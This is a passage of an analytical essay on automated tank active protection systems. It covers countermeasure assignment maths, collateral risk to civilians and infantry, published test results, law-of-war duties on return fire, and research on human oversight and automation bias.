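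A modular design makes it easier to replace a jammer, but the controller then needs correct information about what the new one can do. If it still contains the old jammer's success rate, it may rely on jamming when it should use the gun. The combination could make bad choices even if each product passes its own tests, so somebody has to retest the whole set after a change.

### The choice as an assignment problem

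With several threats and several countermeasures, the subsystem has to decide what to use against what. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. A standard version is to choose the assignment that minimises the expected harm:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The symbols mean the following:

- j is one of the threats, such as drone A.
- i is one of the countermeasures, such as the gun.
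- Vⱼ is the harm that threat j does if it gets through.
- pᵢⱼ is the probability that one use of countermeasure i stops threat j.
- xᵢⱼ is the number of times the subsystem uses countermeasure i against threat j, which can't exceed the supply or the time available.
- Πᵢ multiplies the results for all the countermeasures, which gives the probability that threat j survives everything used against it.
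- Σⱼ adds up the expected harm from all the threats.

Rafael and Elbit don't appear to have published the rules their systems use, so this formula illustrates the problem and may not match what either system calculates.

Suppose the fictional commander has put the interceptor on standby because of the infantry. The tank still has the gun and a jammer, and there is time to use each once. Drone A would do 10 units of harm and the tank cannot jam it, perhaps because its pilot controls it through a fibre-optic cable. Drone B would do 6 units of harm, and the jammer stops it with probability 0.7. The gun stops either drone with probability 0.6.

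If the gun fires at A and the jammer works on B, A gets through with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3. The expected harm is 10 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.8, which is the lowest available.

Now suppose drone A is approaching from the direction of the village, so rounds fired at it will fall there. Someone has set the subsystem's penalty for firing in that direction at 6. Drone B is approaching over empty fields, so firing at it carries no penalty.

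| Plan | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total without penalty | Total with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun on A, jammer on B | 4.00 | 1.80 | **5.80** | 11.80 |
| Gun and jammer on B | 10.00 | 0.72 | 10.72 | **10.72** |
| Jammer on B, gun silent | 10.00 | 1.80 | 11.80 | 11.80 |
| Gun on B, jammer on A | 10.00 | 2.40 | 12.40 | 12.40 |
| Gun and jammer on A | 4.00 | 6.00 | 10.00 | 16.00 |

With the penalty added and everything else unchanged, the best plan is to use both countermeasures on B and none on A. The subsystem lets A, the more dangerous drone, reach the tank because a person decided in advance how much weight to give the villagers' safety relative to the crew's.

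The first two plans differ by 4.92 before the penalty is applied, so the subsystem fires at A if the penalty is 4.9 and lets A through if the penalty is 5. No commander would notice such a small difference in a settings menu, even if the menu showed the number.

The penalty also combines an estimate of how likely an injury is with a judgment about how bad it would be. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a burst towards the village will hurt someone. A penalty of 6 then treats that injury as 60 units of harm, six times as bad as drone A reaching the tank. Using tests and a map of the village, the engineers could find that the chance is really 1 in 20, which would cut the penalty to 3 and make the gun fire at A again. Whether the injury should count as 60 units is a value judgment that no test can settle. The decision to give drone A a harm of 10, which presumably includes the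 danger to the crew, is also a value judgment.

A commander could get the same result by forbidding the gun to fire towards the village at all. This rule is cruder, because it would apply even if the village were empty or the tank faced certain destruction. But the commander can understand it and see on a screen that it is in force. With a penalty inside the software, the commander may not find out that the subsystem will sometimes hold fire and let a drone through until it does so.

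The formula also assumes that countermeasures fail independently, so two that fail 40% and 30% of the time would both fail only 12% of the time. But the gun and the jammer may fail together if the radar has lost track of the drone. The formula makes all the assignments at once, whereas a real subsystem with 20 seconds available might do better by firing at one drone, checking the result and then deciding what to use on the other.

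### Choices that can hurt people outside the tank

Some choices inside the subsystem are only technical, such as how often the radar updates a track or which of two identical launchers facing the same way fires. Changing them may alter the chance of stopping the rocket, but it doesn't shift the danger to someone else. Other choices seem technical but can endanger people nearby. According to Shephard Media, an Iron Fist interceptor can either set off a munition's warhead away from the vehicle or knock the munition off course. Either is acceptable over empty ground, but if infantry are 30 m away, a rocket knocked off course could land among them with its warhead still live.

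The interceptor is another danger, and published accounts disagree about how serious it is. Valpolini understood that Iron Fist's interceptors work by shock wave, which Shephard Media considers safer near people than a fragmentation warhead. But *Iron Fist Active Protection System For Armor Can Shoot Down Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) describes each interceptor as having a high-explosive fragmentation warhead. This matters to the infantry because a blast weakens quickly with distance, while a fragment can injure someone much farther away. Both descriptions could be right if the system has different types of interceptor, but then the commander would need to know which type is loaded.

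Leonardo DRS advertises Trophy's interception as "kinetic (non-explosive)" and says this minimises collateral damage. "Non-explosive" describes only the slugs, which are launched by an explosive charge and keep going if they miss. The company also says Trophy usually stops a munition without setting off its warhead. That reduces the blast near the tank but may leave a damaged warhead on the ground near the infantry. The data sheet mentions zones that crews can set to protect friendly troops, but it doesn't give a safe distance.

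The gun endangers people farther away, because a heavy machine-gun bullet that misses a drone can travel several kilometres and may land far beyond what the crew can see. Jamming carries a smaller risk of the same kind, since a drone that loses its control signal still comes down somewhere, perhaps with its explosive intact.

Mistaken identity can cause harm even when the countermeasure works perfectly. If the subsystem classifies a friendly drone as hostile, a more accurate gun is more likely to destroy it. The consequences are worse if the aircraft has people in it, and air-defence crews have shot down crewed aircraft from their own side. A small gun that covers a few hundred metres around a tank is much less likely to do this than a long-range missile, but a low-flying helicopter could come within its range.

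Doing nothing can hurt bystanders too, because a rocket that explodes against the tank throws fragments of its own. If the tank has explosive reactive armour, which consists of blocks that explode when hit, the rocket can set those off as well. According to the U.S. Army's *Suite of Survivability Enhancement Systems* (2024), a budget document, existing armour of this kind creates a secondary blast hazard for soldiers on foot and nearby vehicles. The commander therefore has to compare the interceptor's danger to the infantry with the danger of leaving it off. Leaving it off might be safer for the infantry if the attack comes from their side of the tank, but it might not be if the rocket will hit the front.

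### What the American tests found

Test firings are an important source of the formula's probabilities for active protection systems. In fiscal 2022, the US Army carried out 39 live-fire tests on a fully working Abrams tank with Trophy, using both live and inert threats. DOT&E reports that some tests included difficult conditions, such as concrete walls, gunfire, nearby vehicles and turning turrets. Trophy intercepted most of the threats, and DOT&E judged it effective against most of them in "basic range conditions and engagements". A year later, in *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, DOT&E called Trophy effective with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles.

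The office didn't publish how many of the 39 tests Trophy passed, so "most" could mean anything from 20 to 38. Trophy did not stop everything, and even 39 successes in 39 tests would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%. The tests also covered many different conditions, so there may have been only a few firings in each. The tests are good evidence that Trophy often works, but the public results aren't enough to work out how often it would stop a rocket fired from a village 300 m away.

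DOT&E also found that the Abrams' own armour adequately protected against debris from a successful interception. The tests included nearby vehicles, but neither published summary has a finding on injuries to soldiers on foot.

Iron Fist did worse. It performed poorly on the Bradley in 2018, and its makers redesigned it substantially. In a second round of tests in 2022, which included rain, mud and urban clutter, it did better but still had deficiencies in stopping threats. The contractor changed the software and calibration many times during these tests. DOT&E concluded that it could not assess the production system from the results, and recommended that the Army repeat the tests once the software was final. Fragments of a stopped warhead are also more likely to get through the Bradley's armour, which is thinner than the Abrams'.

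The Army's account of the same programme was more positive. Dunn (2023), in *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*, reports significant improvements in durability and effectiveness and quotes a general who was "very pleased", but doesn't mention the deficiencies or give any success rates. The two accounts can both be true, because a system can improve a great deal on a poor result and still not be good enough. DOT&E's account is more useful to a commander, who needs to know when the system fails.

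Little has been published about either system since then. DOT&E planned to write a classified report on Iron Fist in fiscal 2025, after a third phase of tests. Neither DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* nor its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the Abrams, the Bradley or active protection. In January 2026, Elbit announced a further $228 million contract to supply Iron Fist for the Bradley. The Army may well have fixed the deficiencies by then, but the contract isn't proof that it did.

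### Drones and attacks from above

The American assessments of Trophy covered rockets and missiles. Evidence that Trophy or Iron Fist can stop drones comes mainly from the manufacturers and their customers. Shephard Media's *Armed drone protection to be added to Iron Fist and Trophy* cites an unnamed source in the Israeli defence ministry, who said that the ministry had urgently asked both companies for this capability and that tests had succeeded.

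In October 2024, Rafael unveiled a version of Trophy that it said could better stop attacks from above. TWZ's *Trophy Armored Vehicle Protection System Gains New Ability To Defeat Drones* explains that earlier versions had limited cover against steeply descending threats. Rafael declined to say how the upgrade works. Its video shows large blasts during interceptions, but TWZ couldn't tell whether they came from more interceptors, a new explosive charge or the threats themselves. If Rafael added a new charge, older assumptions about how close infantry can safely stand may no longer hold.

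Elbit followed in January 2026 with a video of Iron Fist stopping quadcopters and small fixed-wing drones. Trevithick points out that the drones flew roughly level or came down at about 45 degrees, while footage from Ukraine regularly shows much steeper attacks. The video doesn't show how the system would perform against those steeper attacks. Its clips are also selected successes, and it doesn't show how many attempts failed.

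Early in 2026, company officials said that Trophy had succeeded in tests against "Class 2 and Class 3" drones without changes to its basic hardware, according to Shephard Media's article on the two systems. If they meant NATO's classes, the drones weighed more than 150 kg. The small drones that attack tanks in Ukraine are far lighter, so success against large drones would be little evidence that Trophy can stop small ones.

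Small drones are hard to detect partly because they are slow and reflect little radar energy. In July 2026, Ukrainian forces released footage that appears to show a small drone hitting a Russian T-72 tank with no visible response from the tank's Arena-M active protection system. Shephard Media's *Active protection systems* reports the case but says that one encounter can't establish how effective Arena-M is. Another reason for caution is that the article was produced in partnership with Rafael, which sells a competing system.

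Designers can lower the speed and size thresholds to catch more attacking drones, but the system will then also fire at more birds and friendly drones. This trade-off is mild for rockets, but for drones, setting the thresholds is another value judgment, much like setting the penalty for firing towards the village.

Egozi, in *AI Supercharges Rafael's TROPHY Active Protection System for Top-Attack Drone and Missile*, reports that Rafael has added AI to Trophy's detection, classification and interception, and that this shortens the time before the system decides to fire. He gives no test results. Faster classification would help against the rocket, but a commander could find it harder to understand why the system classified a drone as hostile, especially if the software learned the distinction from examples. The US Army's 2024 budget document also lists counter-drone systems and AI among the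 technologies the Army was studying for later versions of its vehicle protection.

### What remains classified

DOT&E's detailed findings on Trophy are in two classified reports, from June 2020 and March 2023. The reports cover exceptions that the office describes publicly only in general terms, and recommendations it has asked the Army to address. The details of Iron Fist's deficiencies are also classified. Exact reaction times and the rules for choosing a countermeasure are not public for either system.

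Most of this secrecy makes sense, because an enemy who knew which angles or distances defeat Trophy would attack from them. That reason doesn't apply to the safe distance for friendly infantry, which every soldier who walks beside the tank needs to know. An army can teach crews that distance, and the conditions in which the system fails, without publishing either. The public record doesn't show how much of this information crews receive, and a commander without it can't properly judge whether to leave automatic mode on with infantry 30 m away.

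## What the commander approves when returning fire

To hit the rocket, the defensive subsystem has to measure its path precisely. It can also extend that path backwards to estimate where the rocket came from, so the interception provides much of the information needed to return fire. In Breaking Defense's *Trophy APS*, an official from Rafael says that Trophy provides "the exact location of the shooter" to its own crew and, by radio, to other vehicles in the formation. He argues that an enemy will keep firing at a tank that only protects itself. Breaking Defense adds that ambush has been the biggest threat to tanks since 1916, and an ambush depends on the attackers staying hidden.

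The official gave no figure for the error. Its size matters a great deal in a village, where a family may be in the next house. The method doesn't work for the drones, because a drone can turn and its pilot may be kilometres away.

### How far off the launch point can be

At 300 m, a bearing error of 2 degrees shifts the indicated launch point sideways by 300 × tan 2°, or about 10 m. On a village street with a row of houses each 10 m wide, a cue meant for the middle of one house would point at the middle of the next. The error has to be below about 1 degree to stay on the right house, and below about 0.1 degrees to pick out a window 1 m wide. An elevation error of 2 degrees shifts the point up or down by about three storeys.

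Some of the error comes from extending the rocket's measured path back to the building. Suppose the radar measures the rocket's sideways position at 100 m and 50 m from the tank, and one measurement is half a metre too far left and the other half a metre too far right. A line through those two points is 4.5 m off at the building. If the first measurement is taken at 250 m instead, with the same errors, the line is only 0.75 m off. A real radar takes many more measurements, which reduces the error, but it usually locates distant objects less accurately. The rocket may also not fly straight, because one with tail fins can turn slightly into a crosswind while its motor burns.

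The radar track also doesn't show where the rocket was launched. If the rocket is fired from 300 m away and the radar first detects it at 250 m, the track is missing the first 50 m, and the rocket could have come from the garden in front of the house, the house itself or a roof behind it. An infrared camera that detects the flash can improve the bearing, but a single camera measures distance poorly.

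Sharing the cue adds another error. A 1-degree compass error doesn't affect the tank's own gun, because the gun turns relative to the same hull as the radar, but it puts the point on other vehicles' maps about 5 m out. If four tanks then aim at the same house, their agreement isn't evidence that it is the right one, because all four are relying on one estimate.

Even when the launch point is located exactly, the person who fired may have left it. Someone moving at 3 m/s can be 30 m away after 10 seconds. Some guided missiles can also be fired from a control unit tens of metres from the launcher, so there may never have been anyone at the launch point.

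### What the machine has settled before the commander looks

Some vehicles can automatically turn a sight or gun towards a cue, which engineers call "slew to cue". In the fictional tank, the remote weapon station turns to the launch point and its camera shows a magnified picture. The commander searches that picture for the shooter before deciding whether to fire.

Magnification alone can determine what the commander finds. A view 3 degrees wide covers about 16 m at 300 m, which is one house and part of each neighbour. If the cue is off by 2 degrees, the wrong house is in the middle of the screen and only 2 or 3 m of the right one is visible at the edge. The shooter's window is probably out of view, so the commander can study the screen for 10 seconds and learn nothing about the person who fired. A view 10 degrees wide would cover about 52 m, or five houses, but a person in a window would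 appear much smaller.

By this point the machine has treated the attack as coming from one place, selected that place, and pointed a particular gun at it, which makes that gun the easiest to use. It has also presented the decision as whether to fire, although the commander might do better to reverse behind a wall or ask the infantry what they saw. The commander can change all of this, but each change takes more time and effort than giving a one-word approval.

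If the estimated direction of the launch may be off by as much as 2 degrees either way, the subsystem could mark a band 20 m wide and leave the crew to search it for smoke, a broken window or a launcher. Those signs are useful because they don't depend on the radar. A small box round one window would give a false impression of accuracy if the subsystem can't locate the launch that precisely, and would encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

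### Self-defence, attack and reprisal

People often call return fire "retaliation", which blurs the differences between self-defence, an attack on a military objective and a reprisal. Self-defence is force used to stop an attack that is under way or imminent. An attack on a military objective is ordinary fighting and needs no provocation. In a war between states, a soldier may fire at an enemy soldier who hasn't fired at anyone, unless the enemy soldier has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. A reprisal is an act that would normally break the law of war, done to make the other side stop breaking it.

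The commander's justification for returning fire can change within seconds. Five seconds after the launch, the shooter is reloading at the window, and the commander can justify firing both as self-defence and as an attack on an enemy fighter. After 30 seconds, the shooter is running away with the launcher, so self-defence is a weaker reason, but an enemy soldier is still a lawful target. A civilian who picked up the launcher is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about when that ends.

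After ten minutes the house is empty and nobody is attacking the tank from it, so self-defence no longer applies. The house is a lawful target only if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage and it still contributes to the enemy's military action, for example because fighters intend to use it again. Firing at it to punish the village would be unlawful.

It wouldn't be a lawful reprisal either. An enemy soldier who fires a rocket at a tank hasn't broken the law of war, so there is no violation for a reprisal to stop. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, also forbids reprisals against civilians and civilian objects. When Britain ratified it, it reserved a narrow right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians. Even that right requires a decision at the highest level of government, so a tank commander could never decide on a reprisal.

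### What the treaty asks of the person who decides

Calling the shot self-defence doesn't remove the duty to protect civilians. Article 49 of the Protocol, which appears in full in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Return fire is therefore an attack, and Article 57 sets out the precautions that go with it. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must:

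- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions, when choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

They must also give civilians an effective warning if circumstances permit, which they rarely would here. The attack must stop if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

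The first duty affects the cue directly. Under Article 52, if there is doubt whether a house is in military use, the attacker must presume that it isn't. If a cue could mean either of two houses, there is doubt about both, so the commander needs more evidence, such as smoke from one window. "Feasible" makes some allowance for danger. Britain understands it to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the shooter may fire again in seconds, a short look may be all that is feasible, but it's hard to see how a crew with a working sight could justify not looking at all.

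Under Article 51, a side that shelters its fighters among civilians breaks the law, but its opponent must still take the precautions. The United States and Israel haven't joined the Protocol, but the ICRC's casebook matches each of these duties to a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Governments have disagreed about how far down the ranks the duties to take precautions go. Switzerland accepted the detailed precautions only for officers commanding a battalion or more, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. *Principle of precautions*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre on cyber defence, warns that care is needed in interpreting what the law requires of those who plan, decide on and carry out an attack. In the fictional tank, the commander clearly decides. The gunner carries out the order but may be the first to see a child at the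 window, and so has to be able to stop.

Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires a certain analysis and that a machine might one day do it as well as a person. Others reply that "those who plan or decide", a phrase Queguiner quotes in a Red Cross journal article on precautions, can only mean people. The second reading seems right about who has the duty, since nobody can hold a computer responsible for failing to meet it. But that doesn't mean a person must do every step by hand. A commander already relies on a rangefinder, and could rely on software to search for people at the windows if there were good evidence that it found them.

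### Whether stopping the rocket is also an attack

If return fire is an attack even when defensive, the interception may be one too. Article 49 makes no exception for defence, and the subsystem uses an explosive charge to destroy something that belongs to the enemy. Destroying an empty enemy truck is an attack, so it isn't obvious why destroying an enemy rocket should be different. A practical reason to accept this reading is that fragments from the interceptor can injure a villager, just as fragments from a shell can.

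The argument against it depends on the words "against the adversary". The rocket has no crew, the enemy has already fired it, and the interceptor only ends violence that someone else began. On this view an interceptor is more like a shield than a weapon. The legal tests are also hard to apply to an interception, since the "military advantage" is mainly the survival of the tank's crew, and letting the rocket hit might injure the same bystanders as intercepting it.

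The first argument seems stronger for countermeasures that use physical force, because the Protocol elsewhere treats violence against objects as attack. It is weaker for jamming, which is hard to call violence unless it makes a drone crash onto someone. The dispute makes little difference to the rocket, because nobody doubts that a rocket in flight is a military object, and Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, whether or not they are attacks.

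The drones are a more important test because one of them might belong to a journalist, and the gun that fires at it may send stray rounds into the village. If firing at a drone counts as an attack, somebody had to verify the target and choose the means. Only the people who wrote the rules for identifying drones and the commander who switched on automatic mode could have done so.

Under either reading, Article 57 does not protect the friendly infantry 30 m away, because its precautions are for civilians. The soldiers' safety depends on rules of engagement, training and the army's safety standards.

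### What an approval fixes and what it leaves open

The duty to choose the means of attack is a problem for the fictional commander if the subsystem makes that choice. A narrow approval permits a single burst of 10 rounds from the machine gun, within the next 10 seconds, at the person holding the launcher in the left-hand upstairs window. A broad approval permits the subsystem to stop the fire from that building by whatever means it selects.

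| Term | Narrow approval | Broad approval |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The person holding the launcher | Anyone the subsystem classifies as an attacker |
| Weapon | Machine gun | Machine gun or main gun |
| Area | One window | The whole building |
| Number of rounds | 10 | As many as the subsystem calculates it needs |
| Duration | 10 seconds | Until the commander cancels it |
| If the target moves | The gun holds fire and the crew asks again | The gun follows the target through the building |
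| If a second launcher appears | The commander must decide again | Already covered, if it is in the same building |

If the building has six windows on this side, the broad approval covers 12 combinations of gun and window, not counting the rounds. The commander can't know which one the subsystem will select, so a responsible commander must be willing to accept the worst of them, which is probably a main-gun shell through the window of an occupied room. If the commander would refuse that shot when asked about it separately, the approval is too broad.

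The commander has good reasons to leave some decisions to the subsystem. A narrow approval may expire while the shooter ducks behind the wall, and every new request takes the commander's attention away from the drones. The subsystem may also aim better than a frightened person and need fewer rounds. The safest decisions to leave to it are those that don't change who can get hurt, such as the correction for wind or the exact moment to fire within the 10 seconds when the shooter is in view. The commander should usually choose the weapon and the area because they determine who else is in danger.

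A limit on the number of rounds can stop the gun before the commander could react to a mistake and press a stop button. At 10 rounds a second, a narrow approval of 10 rounds ends after one second. Without a limit, the gun would fire 20 rounds before a commander who needs 2 seconds to react could stop it. The limit also makes the gun pause, so the crew can look again before deciding on another burst.

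A moving target raises a different problem. If the approval covers the window, it ends when the shooter leaves. If it covers the person, the gun could follow that person into a room full of civilians, and an approval that was reasonable 5 seconds earlier would permit an unlawful attack. The approval could instead cover the person only while they are at that window. The gun would also have to stop firing when it lost sight of them, for instance in dust from its own first burst.

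If a second launcher appears, it matters whether the commander approved one target or a kind of target. If the approval covered any launcher that appears in the village over the next five minutes, the machine would be selecting individual people to attack. Under the American directive, such a machine would normally need senior review, even though the commander had pressed the same button as before.

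### Where designers have drawn the line

Three projects for armoured vehicles have kept the decision to fire with a person, but they differ in what they automate before it.

In 2019 the US Army sought companies to develop ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System, to help gunners in ground vehicles aim. Army Technology quotes the Army as wanting vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than by hand. The Pentagon then clarified that people would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Army Technology took this to mean that operators could veto what the machine proposed, but a person who can veto an attack has not necessarily decided to make it. In the same article, Noel Sharkey, whose work underlies the five-level scale of autonomy, objected to the word "veto". He wanted a person to consider carefully whether the target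 was legitimate before every attack.

The speed target is also a concern. Suppose a crew working by hand takes 9 seconds to find a target and aim, and 6 more to decide whether it is hostile. Three times faster would be 5 seconds in total, so even if the machine found the target and aimed instantly, the crew would still have to identify it faster. The Army may have intended this, since it listed "identify" among the steps to speed up. Faster identification isn't necessarily less accurate if the machine helps the crew see more clearly, but it would need testing with civilians and friendly vehicles in view.

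Russia's T-14 Armata tank has an unmanned turret, and its crew sits in a capsule in the hull. In April 2021, Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, the state-owned company that makes the tank, told the news agency TASS that the tank would choose the target itself but a person would still decide whether to press the button. According to Popular Science's *Russia is building a tank that can pick its own targets*, the tank had by then undergone some combat testing, but without the automatic targeting. Chemezov was describing plans for a tank that Russia also hoped to export, so his statement isn't evidence of how it performs.

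As Chemezov describes it, the person's role amounts to consent. Popular Science places this role between "in the loop" and "on the loop" because, under the definition it uses, a human in the loop also selects the target. The researcher Maaike Verbruggen warned in the article that the role could shrink to rubber-stamping. Whether it does will depend partly on what the person approves by pressing the button. Chemezov didn't explain whether that is one shot with a named weapon or a longer attack, or what the tank does if the target moves after the person presses the button.

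The newest of the three projects leaves out firing. On 7 October 2026, General Dynamics Land Systems, which makes the Abrams, announced an agreement with Primordial Labs to bring its voice-control software, Anura, to combat vehicles. Crews would say what they want in ordinary language, and Anura would operate sensors, displays, communications and uncrewed systems. The announcement doesn't list weapons among these. Drawing on an interview Primordial's founder gave to Breaking Defense, the Czech news site Centrum.cz reports that Anura can't carry out an order to fire because it has no control over the guns. According to the site, the companies left firing out because it is not easy to verify and certify for safety, unlike the functions they included.

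That reason is practical, so the boundary could move if certification became easier. The product is also at an early stage. Singsit (2026) reports in *GDLS and Primordial Labs partner on natural language vehicle control* that the companies have agreed to explore the technology, and Centrum.cz reports that no prototype of the new Abrams has it yet. A General Dynamics executive expects it in future upgrade packages and thinks it will help crews work faster, according to an Axios report relayed in Sky News Arabia's *الدبابات تسمع وتنفذ.. تقنية جديدة تغير ساحة القتال*.

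Smaller crews are a large part of the appeal. Chip.pl's *Cześć Abrams, rozwal wrogi czołg* (2026) notes that the new Abrams will have three crew members instead of four, who will have more sensors and drones to manage. The headline means "Hi Abrams, smash the enemy tank". This is reportedly the only kind of order that Anura won't carry out.

Anura doesn't control the guns, but it is still part of the engagement chain because it can control what the commander sees. Suppose the fictional commander says "camera north-east" and the software registers "north-west". The commander may then search the wrong end of the village and approve fire based on what the camera shows there. New Atlas' *If I could talk to the Main Battle Tank* predicts that crews will need helmet microphones because tanks are so noisy. Centrum.cz describes an earlier demonstration in which the software rejected an unintelligible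 command and sounded an alert. That sensible safeguard wouldn't catch a command that the software mistook for another valid one.

Drones make the boundary less clear. Primordial has also worked under an Army contract on voice control for small drones launched from vehicles, and the October announcement doesn't distinguish armed drones from unarmed ones. An order to send a drone to the building only helps the commander look if the drone carries a camera, but the same order could start an attack without anyone using the tank's guns if it carries a warhead.

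## Whether the commander has the time and information to decide

A commander can set tight limits on return fire and still approve it without knowing whether the target is right. Limiting fire to one window and 10 rounds protects the family next door only if the commander has had time to look at the right house and has seen enough to recognise the shooter. The commander may also have to decide about the drones in the same few seconds.

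### What silence does under consent and under a veto

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) treat consent and a veto as differing in only one real way, which is what happens if the person does nothing. In their model of a weapon that classifies targets, a person always decides whether to engage, and the arrangement determines only whether that decision requires an action. This seems right for a commander who reaches a decision every time. But when a commander is too busy or distracted to decide, the arrangement determines whether the weapon fires.

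| Problem | Under consent | Under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| The commander looks away | The weapon holds fire, and the attacker may shoot again | The weapon fires with nobody checking |
| Requests arrive too fast | They queue, and the commander may say yes just to clear them | Most shots happen before the commander reaches them |
| The link to the weapon fails | No "yes" can arrive, so the weapon holds fire | No "no" can arrive, so the weapon fires unless its designers made it stop |

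Designers have no easy answer to a failed link between the commander and a weapon that fires unless vetoed. If the weapon keeps firing when the link fails, the enemy can jam a veto and the weapon will fire as if the commander had allowed it. If it stops, the enemy can disable it by jamming. The problem is smaller in a crewed tank, where a cable can connect the commander's button to the gun. But the commander may also need the radio to ask the infantry what they saw, and the enemy can jam that.

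A veto also requires sustained attention, which people find difficult. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, call requiring approval "management by consent" and allowing a veto "management by exception". They prefer consent when there is time, because it keeps the operator active. Long periods of smooth running, monotony and fatigue make people trust a system and disregard signs that it is wrong. A tank crew might watch the subsystem classify 50 drones correctly before it marks a friendly one as hostile. Consent reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a commander who has approved 50 engagements may approve the next out of habit.

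### How long people need to notice, judge and act

In laboratory tests, people waiting for a light usually take about a quarter of a second to press a single button once it appears. Drivers often need 1 to 1.5 seconds to reach the brake when they meet an unexpected obstacle. Neither task requires identifying who an object belongs to, so the 2 seconds the fictional commander has for a veto are realistic only if the commander is already watching and has one obvious thing to stop.

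The 5 seconds allowed for consent seems too short for return fire. Suppose the commander takes 1 second to notice the request, 2 to find the house on the screen, 1 to check each of its six windows, and 1 to decide and speak. That comes to 10 seconds, without rechecking anything.

Now suppose the request appears 5 seconds after the sensors detect the drones. The commander finishes dealing with it at 15 seconds, but the tank's gun had to start turning towards the drones by 12 seconds. The commander had time to decide about the request or the drones, but not both. If the gun needs the commander's consent to fire, it has missed its first chance to shoot at the drones. If it can fire unless the commander vetoes it, it has already engaged a drone that may belong to the infantry while the commander was dealing with the request.

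### What experiments have found about machine advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simple version of the commander's task. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by shape, and practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers they saw a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

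People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. When the advice came from AI, those who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more makes them discerning.

That conclusion is uncertain because the 23% includes changes from a wrong answer to a right one. People with the strongest background might change their answers less often because they judge better or because they are more stubborn. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence for better judgment. Among participants who did badly during practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

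Many participants also couldn't do the task. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of 5 in the practice round, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to follow a system that is supposedly well tested, so changing an answer to match the system's isn't clearly automation bias.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of the same experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were no older than 25. In practice, the cadets got 77% right, against 52% for the public. In some easier rounds, the AI's advice was wrong but participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes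 to AI, the researchers estimate that the cadets changed to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds and the public in 18.2%.

These percentages include rounds in which the participant was already wrong and so had no right answer to give up. If both groups were as accurate under time pressure as in practice, then when participants had been right, bad advice misled cadets about 11% of the time and members of the public about 35%.

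Kahn and colleagues suggest military training as an explanation but say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small course credit, and the public had taken the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread. The cadets also haven't commanded anyone in combat. Still, the result counts against the idea that soldiers simply accept a machine's output.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. In their first experiment, 135 people took part in a simulated drone campaign. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a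 missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%.

Time pressure doesn't explain this, because participants could think for as long as they liked once the image had reappeared. But they couldn't look at the symbol again, while the cadets in the easier rounds could compare the aircraft's visible features with a guide. This may be why so many more people gave way to the robot. A commander who can see smoke at one window is in much the same position as those cadets. If dust hides the house, the commander has little except memory and the cue, like the people in the drone simulation.

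Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Those who switched to the robot's answer were no more confident in it than they had been in their own. When the robot agreed with them, they became more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend the task to represent real military procedure, so the 58.3% figure isn't a forecast for tank crews.

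In these three experiments, people formed their own view before receiving advice. The fictional commander sees the cue first and may never form a separate view. That could make the commander easier to mislead than the participants were, although none of the experiments tested this.

Pressure probably adds to the problem. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites earlier research that found people defer to machines more under stress. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found that people relied more on the AI when time was short, and that wrong advice then appeared to do more harm. But AI help also seemed to reduce the overall drop in performance under time pressure, and automation bias wasn't the main bias in the experiment.

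*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their real jobs. This is somewhat reassuring for tank commanders, who are experts with a great deal at stake, but they may have much less time than the experts in those studies.

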